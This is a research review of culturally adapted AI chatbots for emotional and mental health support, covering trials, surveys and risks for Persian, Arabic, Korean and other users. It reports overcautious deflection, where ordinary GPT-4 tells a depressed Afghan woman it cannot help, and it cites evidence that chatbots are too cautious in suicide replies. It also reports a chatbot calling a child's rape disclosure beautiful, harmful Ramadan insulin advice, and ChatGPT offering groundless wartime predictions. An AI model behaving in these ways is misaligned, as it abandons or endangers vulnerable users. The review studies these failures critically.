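A.X did not differ significantly from GPT-4o in supportiveness or cultural appropriateness, but all three small models scored significantly lower for safety. Even the best averages were near the middle of the scale. The study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how small models compare with today's leading ones.

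Han and colleagues sometimes describe the similar scores as "statistical equivalence", though they acknowledge that they did not formally test for it. They report that A.X equalled or beat GPT-4o in 84.2% of paired ratings for cultural appropriateness. That figure includes ties, and the two averages are almost identical, so GPT-4o probably equalled or beat A.X about as often.

The study also can't show that the training improved anything, because the psychiatrists did not rate the models before training. A.X may already have written suitable Korean replies. Being developed in Korea was not enough alone, since EXAONE, also a Korean model, scored about the same as Llama after identical training.

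Individual psychiatrists hardly agreed about either model's cultural appropriateness, though they seemed to agree more about A.X than about GPT-4o. The intraclass correlations were 0.575 for A.X and 0.211 for GPT-4o when averaged over ten raters, but only about 0.12 and 0.03 for a single psychiatrist. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's replies sometimes followed Korean norms and sometimes Western ones. But if the replies had clearly differed in fit, the psychiatrists should have been able to tell them apart, which would have raised the correlation.

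Relying on GPT-5 to rate the same replies would have been misleading. It scored A.X at 4.38 and GPT-4o at 3.72 for cultural appropriateness, a gap of 0.66, while the psychiatrists' scores differed by only 0.01. It also rated GPT-4o slightly below A.X for safety, whereas the psychiatrists rated GPT-4o higher. GPT-5's scores also indirectly affected the replies, because the researchers had used them to choose settings for the small models but left GPT-4o on its default settings.

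One of the published safety figures for GPT-4o must be wrong. Han and colleagues report that 86% of its safety ratings were 4 or 5 and that the average was 3.33, but the average would be at least 3.58 even if all the other ratings were 1. The significant difference in safety comes from a separate test, so this error alone is no reason to dismiss it.

### Adapting existing therapy texts

A model can also adapt a therapy text before any client sees it, as in the Arabic experiment by Demetry and colleagues. One of their two exercises teaches people to face their fears in steps, and the other to notice automatic thoughts. The AI and the psychologist worked from the same instructions, based on Bernal's framework, except that the AI was also told to act as a psychologist.

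The AI versions scored higher on cultural relevance only for the text that raters read first. Their advantage there was clear for symbols and concepts, such as local ways of describing depression, but not for dialect and jargon. Raters also answered eight questions about how acceptable the exercise was, including whether they liked it and how much effort it took. For the first text, the AI versions averaged 3.48 out of 5 and the psychologist's 3.31, which was not a significant difference. For the second, the AI versions averaged 3.39 and the psychologist's 3.41.

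Demetry and colleagues chose a sample of 128 people to detect a medium-sized difference, about two points on the 25-point relevance scale. They did not specify the largest difference that would still be unimportant. Researchers must set that limit first to establish equivalence, then show that the true difference is likely to be smaller.

Their published results still allow a rough check of equivalence. For the text that raters read second, the AI versions scored 0.3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This would count as equivalence if the limit were two points, but not if it were one. For the text they read first, the test results imply an AI advantage of about 1.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, which exceeds both limits. The experiment therefore can't establish equivalence, but it makes it unlikely that Arabic speakers would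 find these AI texts much less relevant than this psychologist's.

The sample limits what this result can show about therapy. Of the 581 people who completed the experiment, Demetry and colleagues excluded 453 because they were not Arabic-speaking immigrants or refugees, or had finished in under ten minutes. The remaining participants were not patients, and they only read the exercises. Someone with panic attacks might find an example culturally familiar and still not understand what to do.

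### Cost, privacy and stereotypes

Guidelines take the least work of these changes, since a developer writes them once. With Aya, they raised the judge's scores for emotional support as well as cultural awareness. Training takes more work because professionals have to write or check many replies. Han and colleagues cite low running costs as a reason to use small models, but they did not measure speed or cost. They also had computing time for only a limited period, so they could not compare their unusually intensive training with a more ordinary kind.

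For therapy texts, the time saved by using AI depends on how much checking the AI version needs. In the Arabic experiment, the psychologist spent 4.5 hours, including two on review and proofreading. If checking an AI version also took two hours, using AI would save at most 2.5 hours, or a little over half the time. A clinic that published the text unchecked would save more time but could miss a dangerous mistake.

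Small models can run on a clinic's own computers, so clients' messages can stay there whether the developer changes the prompt or the training. The models in the CultureCare experiment ran on a single graphics processor. Training on private diaries creates a different privacy risk, because a model may memorise a passage and repeat it to someone else, and 20 passes through the data could make that more likely. Han and colleagues removed names and places with automatic tools, but they acknowledge that some may remain, and they did not formally test for memorisation. Adapting a standard exercise carries much less risk because it does not require any client's story.

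A cultural prompt can also replace a Western assumption with a stereotype. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models often relied on stereotypes when playing Middle Eastern, Hispanic and nonbinary people. Descriptions of non-White characters, for example, often emphasised "heritage" or "culture". The wording of the prompt affected how often this happened. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) reports that details models added to suit a nationality overlapped with a collection of known stereotypes. Xu and Abdullah also cite research in which models assigned a nationality linked certain emotions too strongly to particular countries.

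In counselling, a model that knows only that a woman is Iranian might assume she fears her father or is ashamed of refusing a suitor. Leaving out her nationality might not prevent this. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) reports that replacing a stated nationality with a typical name reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them. Writing in Persian could also prompt such assumptions.

Marked signals are probably less likely than role-play to lead to stereotyping, because they direct the model to what the woman wrote about her own mother and aunt. This has not been shown directly, since Liu and colleagues measured stereotyping only as part of a broader score for cultural knowledge. Training can instead fit a model too closely to one group. The Korean training diaries came from 267 women, 26 men and 87 people whose sex was missing from the data, so Han and colleagues warn that their models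 may suit men less well.

### Ratings and recovery

Higher ratings for fit don't necessarily mean clients will feel better. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), a comparison of models' answers with therapists', warns that a poorly rated answer may still have more therapeutic value.

The trial in Afghanistan by Sahab and colleagues comes closest to testing this link, because it measured distress after changing only GPT-4's instructions. But the published replies suggest that the result may partly reflect whether the chatbot continued the conversation or tried to end it. When a woman wrote that she felt depressed, ordinary GPT-4 apologised, told her it could not provide the help she needed, and suggested talking to a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive version also recommended a professional, but it offered to keep her company and invited her to say more.

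The women's ratings also provide little support for an effect of cultural fit. On a scale from −24 to 24, they rated the supportive version 12.0 for responding with empathy, compared with 7.4 for ordinary GPT-4. The scores for understanding them were almost identical (13.0 and 12.9). If better cultural fit had caused the improvement, the women would probably have felt better understood.

Sahab and colleagues also measured how closely the women and the chatbot matched in their use of small English words such as pronouns and articles. They report that closer matching went with a greater reduction in distress (r = −0.35). This accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much the women's distress changed. The correlation could arise because women who were already feeling better wrote more like the chatbot.

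Trials in other languages show that an adapted chatbot may help, but not that the adaptation is responsible. In *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 Chinese university students to a chatbot or a waiting list for seven days. Experts and students had helped adapt the chatbot, which used indirect wording and Chinese idioms and took account of family harmony and fear of losing face. Depression fell by 0.71 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.60, but the chatbot had no significant effect on anxiety. Because the chatbot was compared only with a waiting list, the trial can't show whether an unadapted chatbot in Chinese would have worked as well.

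*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a pilot trial with the same limitation. It compared a Spanish-language chatbot, which Latina mothers helped design, with a club that sent participants children's books. Only 30 women took part, and their symptoms were mild at the start, so there was little room for improvement.

Language also limits who can join a trial. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with both ChatGPT and a group that only completed assessments. Although a Czech university led the trial, all 185 participants were English speakers.

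Research on older digital programmes gives reason for caution about the benefits of cultural adaptation. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* describes a review of 55 studies of culturally adapted online and mobile programmes for mental disorders, none of which compared the adapted version with the original. A second review pooled 13 trials of health-promotion programmes and found the adapted versions no better than their controls, except for long-term effects on physical activity. Nine of those trials changed only surface features such as language, so they provide little evidence about deeper adaptation.

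More flexible conversation has no proven advantage. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in depression outcomes between chatbots that write their own replies and those that choose from prepared ones. The comparison rests on limited evidence and doesn't prove that the two types work equally well.

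Most of the chatbot trials are also too small to detect the likely benefit of better fit. Arundell and colleagues found a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between adapted therapy and other active treatment. If culturally adapting a chatbot had an effect of the same size, a trial comparing adapted and unadapted versions would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the benefit were 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 390 in each group. The Afghan trial had 20 women in each group, and the Chinese trial had 50 students.

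## Use for emotional and health support, and its risks

Most people who ask a chatbot for support do so in private, with whatever model is available to them, and not in a trial where researchers choose the chatbot, recruit the users and measure how they feel afterwards. Researchers learn about these private users mainly from surveys and interviews, and about the risks mainly by sending test messages to chatbots.

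### Who asks chatbots for support

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries in November 2025. They asked whether respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, including managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection. About 20% had done so in France, Germany and the Netherlands, 49% in Spain and 59% in the United Kingdom.

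Their overall figure of 28.9% is probably lower than the average for the seven countries. It implies about 1,340 users, or roughly 190 per country, which is close to the recruitment target of 200 people per country. The researchers therefore seem to have kept recruiting in each country until they had nearly 200 users. If so, countries where few people use chatbots this way contributed more respondents and pulled the overall figure down.

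About half of these users (49.4%) wanted help with stress or anxiety and 17.6% wanted company, but 44.9% said they were experimenting out of curiosity.

Worldwide figures are higher but rougher. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month and 15% use it daily. *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, from the same organisation, reports that each survey round had about 1,000 participants from 70 countries. That averages about 15 people per country, which is too few to estimate use in Iran or Bangladesh. Participants also answered through an online system that uses AI, which may attract people who already like the technology.

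*Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia* found that 43.5% of 533 people had used chatbots for psychological support or mental health information, including people who only looked up a symptom. More respondents disagreed (38.4%) than agreed (29.1%) that a chatbot helped them manage their emotions better.

Comparable figures for Iran, Afghanistan and Bangladesh are hard to find. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered 1,864 responses from young people, with Kenya, Nigeria, India and Nepal among the largest contributors. It covers AI use in general, and the reasons it lists for not using AI include poor technology and infrastructure. Any online survey of chatbot users would miss people who don't use AI for those reasons.

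The evidence for Persian speakers consists of small studies and individual accounts. *Investigating the Dimensions of Interaction and the Nature of Human Experience* describes interviews with 16 users of Mana, a Persian chatbot that plays the role of a psychologist. The researchers recruited the participants, aged 20 to 38, through student groups in Tehran province. One theme of the interviews was that Mana's solutions and analysis of problems were inadequate.

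WBHM's *Alone in Tehran, a young Iranian turns to ChatGPT and video games* profiles Roxana, a 31-year-old shop manager. When Israel bombed Tehran in June 2025, her psychotherapist fled the city, and she turned to ChatGPT during panic attacks. She said its reassurance that this was only a nervous attack and would pass helped her a lot. ChatGPT is restricted in Iran, but people can reach it through proxies.

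Roxana drinks, although Iran bans alcohol, and many of her friends are atheists, so advice meant for a devout "average" Iranian would not suit her.

Khozaei, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perceived Social Support (PSS) of ChatGPT among Female Migrants*, interviewed 64 women who had moved to Gulf countries for work within the previous year. The women valued ChatGPT-3.5 for comfort, information and practical help, but missed human warmth and found that its feedback lacked depth. All of them had degrees and professional jobs, and already used ChatGPT regularly, in English. The study therefore left out domestic workers with little English and women who had tried ChatGPT and given up.

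### The care people would otherwise get

Many of these people could not see a therapist instead. Sahab and colleagues cite 2016 figures of 0.231 psychiatrists and 0.296 psychologists per 100,000 people in Afghanistan, or roughly 80 psychiatrists and 100 psychologists for a population of about 35 million. In 2020, there were 13 mental health workers of all kinds per 100,000 people worldwide, but only 2.8 in South Asia and 1.6 in Africa.

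Sahab and colleagues write that in Afghanistan it is often unacceptable to share one's problems even with friends and relatives. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that civil-society groups in India said women may find it easier to ask a chatbot than their families about sensitive subjects such as reproductive health. The groups also saw chatbots as early support for people who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Varma (2026), in the Indian opinion article *ChatGPT as Therapist*, describes a student who talks to ChatGPT most nights before bed, and treats such use as a symptom of a health system that people can't reach.

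Some users may prefer an adviser who doesn't share local norms. The woman with the unwanted suitor already knows what her mother and her aunt think, and a chatbot can't tell either of them what she says. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, users rated being able to express feelings without fear of human judgement 4.10 out of 5 on average, almost as high as low cost (4.12) and round-the-clock availability (4.26). Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, found that students liked the anonymity.

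An Iranian therapist living abroad can offer some of the same distance while knowing the culture. *Remaining in Light* (Halasa, 2025) describes exiled therapists who treat clients in Iran by video or telephone, sometimes without seeing their faces. But there are few such therapists, and they aren't available at all hours.

Human therapy doesn't always fit a person's culture either. *From stigma to status* analyses 1,309 Persian posts about therapy on X from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half were positive, but others described conflicts over money, expressed cultural doubts or compared therapy with fortune-telling and religious guidance. A fair assessment would therefore compare a chatbot with the therapist, relative or preacher the person could actually consult, who would have faults too.

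Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users to have a higher degree and to rate their own social standing highly. Bernaerts and colleagues found that many users were already familiar with professional mental health care, as Roxana was. If the same is true in poorer countries, chatbots may mostly help people who already have other options, which would weaken the case for them as a substitute for missing care.

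It is also unclear how much language models help. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, 73% of 270 people who used ChatGPT for support rated it helpful or very helpful, and only one found it no help. But people who got nothing from it had probably stopped using it and so weren't in the sample.

The Afghan trial is a better test because it included a waiting list. The women who used the supportive version of GPT-4 improved by about 0.74 standard deviations compared with those on the waiting list. Distress rose among those who used ordinary GPT-4, but only by 1.5 points more than on the waiting list, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points less to 5 points more. The trial therefore doesn't show whether using ordinary GPT-4 was better or worse than being on the waiting list.

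Apart from general words, the women in that trial wrote most often about work, education, life and the Taliban. A standard suggestion such as taking a course, even if kindly worded, would have been useless to many of them, because neither a chatbot nor a therapist can reopen closed universities.

### How a poor fit could lead to harm

A badly fitting reply does harm only if the person acts on it or stops looking for help, and ends up worse off as a result. Researchers have observed some of these steps in real users, inferred others from tests with invented messages, and supported the rest only by argument. None of the studies described here follows a user from a badly fitting reply to an injury.

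A model may miss signs of distress. Even in English, *Between Help and Harm* (2025) points out, people in crisis often ask about methods of self-harm as if they only wanted information. An idiom of distress makes the message even less direct. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, includes Mexican Spanish partly because its indirect expressions of distress differ from those of English. The paper notes that the largest published benchmark in the field covers only single exchanges in English. A chatbot could pass such a test and still mistake the Persian phrase *delam az zendegi sard shode* ("my heart has gone cold toward life") for boredom.

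Tests support the first step of this chain, since models underrated the severity of more posts in Chinese than in English. The later steps are inferred. A person whose distress goes unnoticed might give up, but might also tell a friend the next day.

A human listener can catch some of what a model misses. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) examines models that read transcripts of helpline calls. The researchers want the models only to support staff, for example by flagging calls for a supervisor. They argue that a model should flag too many calls rather than too few, because an unnecessary review takes a few minutes and a missed caller could die. Their evidence comes from one helpline in one country, and only 528 of its 987 transcripts were usable.

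This reasoning doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot that talks to someone alone, because no supervisor reviews its false alarms before they reach the user. A person who used an idiom for ordinary sadness may get a list of emergency numbers, which could be frightening or humiliating. *Between Help and Harm* warns of unwarranted escalation and added stigma.

### Crisis numbers and medical advice

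The best test evidence of poor fit in a crisis concerns emergency phone numbers. Polish researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots and published the results in August 2025. According to Scienceline, a science news site, 24 were mental health chatbots and five were general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that more than half gave only marginally sufficient answers and nearly half gave inadequate ones. Most of the chatbots that gave an emergency number gave an American one, and only just over half gave the right number even after the researchers stated their location.

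The test measured fit to a country, not to a language. A Persian speaker could be in Tehran, Kabul or Toronto, so the language of a message isn't enough to determine which number to give. The leading chatbots may also have improved since 2025.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide to how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm, includes a typical reply to a message about suicide. The reply gives one number for the United States and Canada and another for the United Kingdom. It tells everyone else to contact local emergency services, which is correct but of little practical use to a woman in Kabul.

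*Between Help and Harm* argues that sending someone to a helpline that is closed or doesn't exist can deepen their distress and erode their trust. Wrong numbers are well documented, but their effect on callers is only argued. Even a working number may not suit someone who fears the authorities if the state runs the helpline.

A reply that gives only a phone number also offers little support. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that developers may have made chatbots too cautious. The rest of the reply matters more for someone with no local service to call.

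In ordinary health advice, the effect of language is less clear. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested what three chatbots tell people with diabetes who want to fast. This is a question of both medicine and cultural fit, because someone who takes their usual insulin without eating can develop dangerously low blood sugar. Simply telling a devout person not to fast may be safe advice that they ignore. Each chatbot answered 46 questions in English and 46 in Arabic, and the researchers compared the answers with international guidelines. The table shows the replies that were harmful or contradicted the guidelines:

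| Chatbot | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 (15.2%) | 5 (10.9%) |
| Copilot | 2 (4.3%) | 6 (13.0%) |
| Gemini | 2 (4.3%) | 8 (17.4%) |
| All three | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

Arabic speakers received more harmful replies overall, but ChatGPT did worse in English. The researchers found no significant effect of language on accuracy, completeness or safety, although the effect on safety was close to significant (p = 0.064). In English, 76.8% of replies fully followed the guidelines, compared with 77.5% in Arabic. The difference of eight harmful replies could be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify a bigger test. In either language, a user who asked several questions could easily receive at least one harmful answer.

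### Family danger, shame and misplaced trust

Advice that assumes relatives are safe can expose someone to danger from their family. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, reports suggestions that chatbots should offer local helpline numbers and let users add the contact details of trusted relatives. This would be a sensible precaution for many people, but if the woman with the unwanted suitor had entered her mother's number months earlier, an automatic alert could reveal to her parents that she had been discussing them with a chatbot. This risk is inferred from known family circumstances, not from an observed case.

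The person typing may also be the source of the danger. In the Bangla collection, a parent asked for help with a son, and parents elsewhere may ask a chatbot how to deal with a disobedient daughter. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation, but gave the other two simpler and more hedged advice. The audit didn't vary language or culture, but it shows that a model's advice depends on who seems to be asking, so a test that uses only first-person messages would miss part of the problem.

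A reply can also add to a person's shame and lead them to stop asking for help. Sahab and colleagues suggest that ordinary GPT-4's direct referral to a professional could have this effect in Afghanistan, where seeking help carries stigma. Their trial couldn't test this because the women couldn't show discomfort by leaving early. The researchers paid them and monitored the conversations to make sure that each lasted at least 50 minutes. Users at home can close the app at any time, so a company could study the effect by comparing how often they leave after different kinds of referral in each language.

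Fluent text may also win more trust than it deserves. In the surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, half of the participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest. Roxana asked ChatGPT when the war would end, and it said 10 or 12 more days might be needed. The war ended eight or nine days later, but ChatGPT had no sound basis for its fairly close guess. It also told her which room of her flat was safest. Her account shows that people rely on chatbots for judgements that chatbots can't make reliably, though it records no harm.

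If users are prone to the same halo effect as raters, better Persian could make them trust bad advice more. Developers who improve the wording of replies before the quality of the advice could then increase the risk, though this is only a hypothesis.

Javad Abbasi Jondani, an Iranian clinical psychologist, argues that chatbots without proper safeguards can reinforce unhelpful psychological habits, according to PsyPost's *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*. For example, someone with constant health worries can ask a chatbot for reassurance a hundred times a night. A chatbot could reinforce such habits in any language, however well its replies fit the culture.

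### Confiding under surveillance

Roxana, an Iranian, didn't want her full name published because she feared arrest for speaking to foreign media, but she had told ChatGPT about her anxieties, her money problems and the layout of her home. Other Iranians may tell a chatbot about drinking, a secret relationship, leaving Islam or being gay, any of which could lead to legal trouble or violence if the wrong person read the conversation.

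Surveillance in Iran is well documented. Filterwatch (2025), a project that monitors internet control in the country, reports that researchers identified Iranian victims of commercial spyware for the first time in May 2025. Two of the three were in Iran. It also describes phishing attacks and a marked rise in digital repression of women. Blout, a scholar of Iran, describes a woman who walked through a square in 2024 with her headscarf around her neck. Within 15 minutes she received a text message ordering her to correct her clothing. Her father had also received a message, and called to scold her for endangering the family.

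That case shows how state surveillance can lead to family pressure within minutes. Neither example involves the authorities using a chatbot conversation, so the risk to chatbot users is inferred from what spyware and a confiscated phone can reveal. A relative who knows the phone's passcode could read the conversations without spyware.

Privacy also conflicts with cultural fit. To give useful advice to the woman with the unwanted suitor, a model needs details from her about how her father reacts when someone refuses him, whether her aunt can keep a secret, and where she could go. These details make the reply fit better, but they also create a record of her plans. Memory adds to the problem because it keeps that record from one conversation to the next. Sahab and colleagues turned memory off in both of their chatbots, partly to protect the women's privacy, whereas PsychoLexTherapy includes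 it to improve the replies.

A model that runs on the user's own device keeps messages off a company's servers, but someone else who uses the device could still read them. A chatbot could reduce this risk by asking early on whether anyone else can see the conversation, not asking for names, and making deletion easy. It should also avoid notifications that reveal the subject.

### Documented failures and what they prove

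Some chatbot replies would be appalling in any culture, so a serious failure isn't necessarily a cultural one. The review of ethical challenges describes an English-language exchange in which a tester posed as a child and told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot apologised, then said that this showed how much the child cared about "connexion" and called that beautiful.

To attribute an injury to cultural misfit, an investigator would need a transcript showing a bad reply, and would also need to know what a local listener would have understood, what the person did after reading the reply, and whether a better reply would have changed what they did. People seldom share such conversations, and a user may not realise that the model missed an idiom. The surveys and interviews described here covered use and attitudes, so they can't show how often such injuries occur.

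### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

Professional bodies already expect human therapists to take account of language and culture. When good care depends on understanding a client's culture or language, the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to get the training they need or refer the client to someone else. The code doesn't bind software companies, and a chatbot that writes poor Dari doesn't normally refer the user to a better alternative.

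The World Health Organization warned more generally, in its non-binding 2021 guidance on AI for health, that systems trained mainly on data from rich countries may not work well for people in poorer ones. It advised developers to design for a variety of settings.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Such a rule helps only if the chatbot recognises those thoughts, and one that does so in English could still miss a Persian idiom that expresses them. A rule that counts referrals also doesn't measure whether the chatbot asked a good question first.

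*Between Help and Harm* recommends that crisis replies take account of the user's location and language, and that payment or registration never block access to help in a crisis. It also recommends that chatbots ask about risk before a crisis is obvious and follow up afterwards. The researchers in the Arabic helpline study want models tested on calls as they arrive, because a selected set of old calls may be easier for them to handle. They also want staff to know in advance how many extra reviews to expect each week.

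*EMPATH* argues for testing the whole system that people use, including its filters and instructions, over several turns of conversation. This matters for smaller languages because, even when the underlying model is safe, the filter may recognise only English warning signs.

A company's claim that its chatbot "supports Persian" shows only that it can write the language. To judge the risk, users and regulators would need to know how many messages about suicide the system missed in Persian compared with English, who wrote those messages, and whether the emergency numbers worked in each Persian-speaking country. Results for Iran and Afghanistan should be separate, since a correct answer in one country can be useless in the other.
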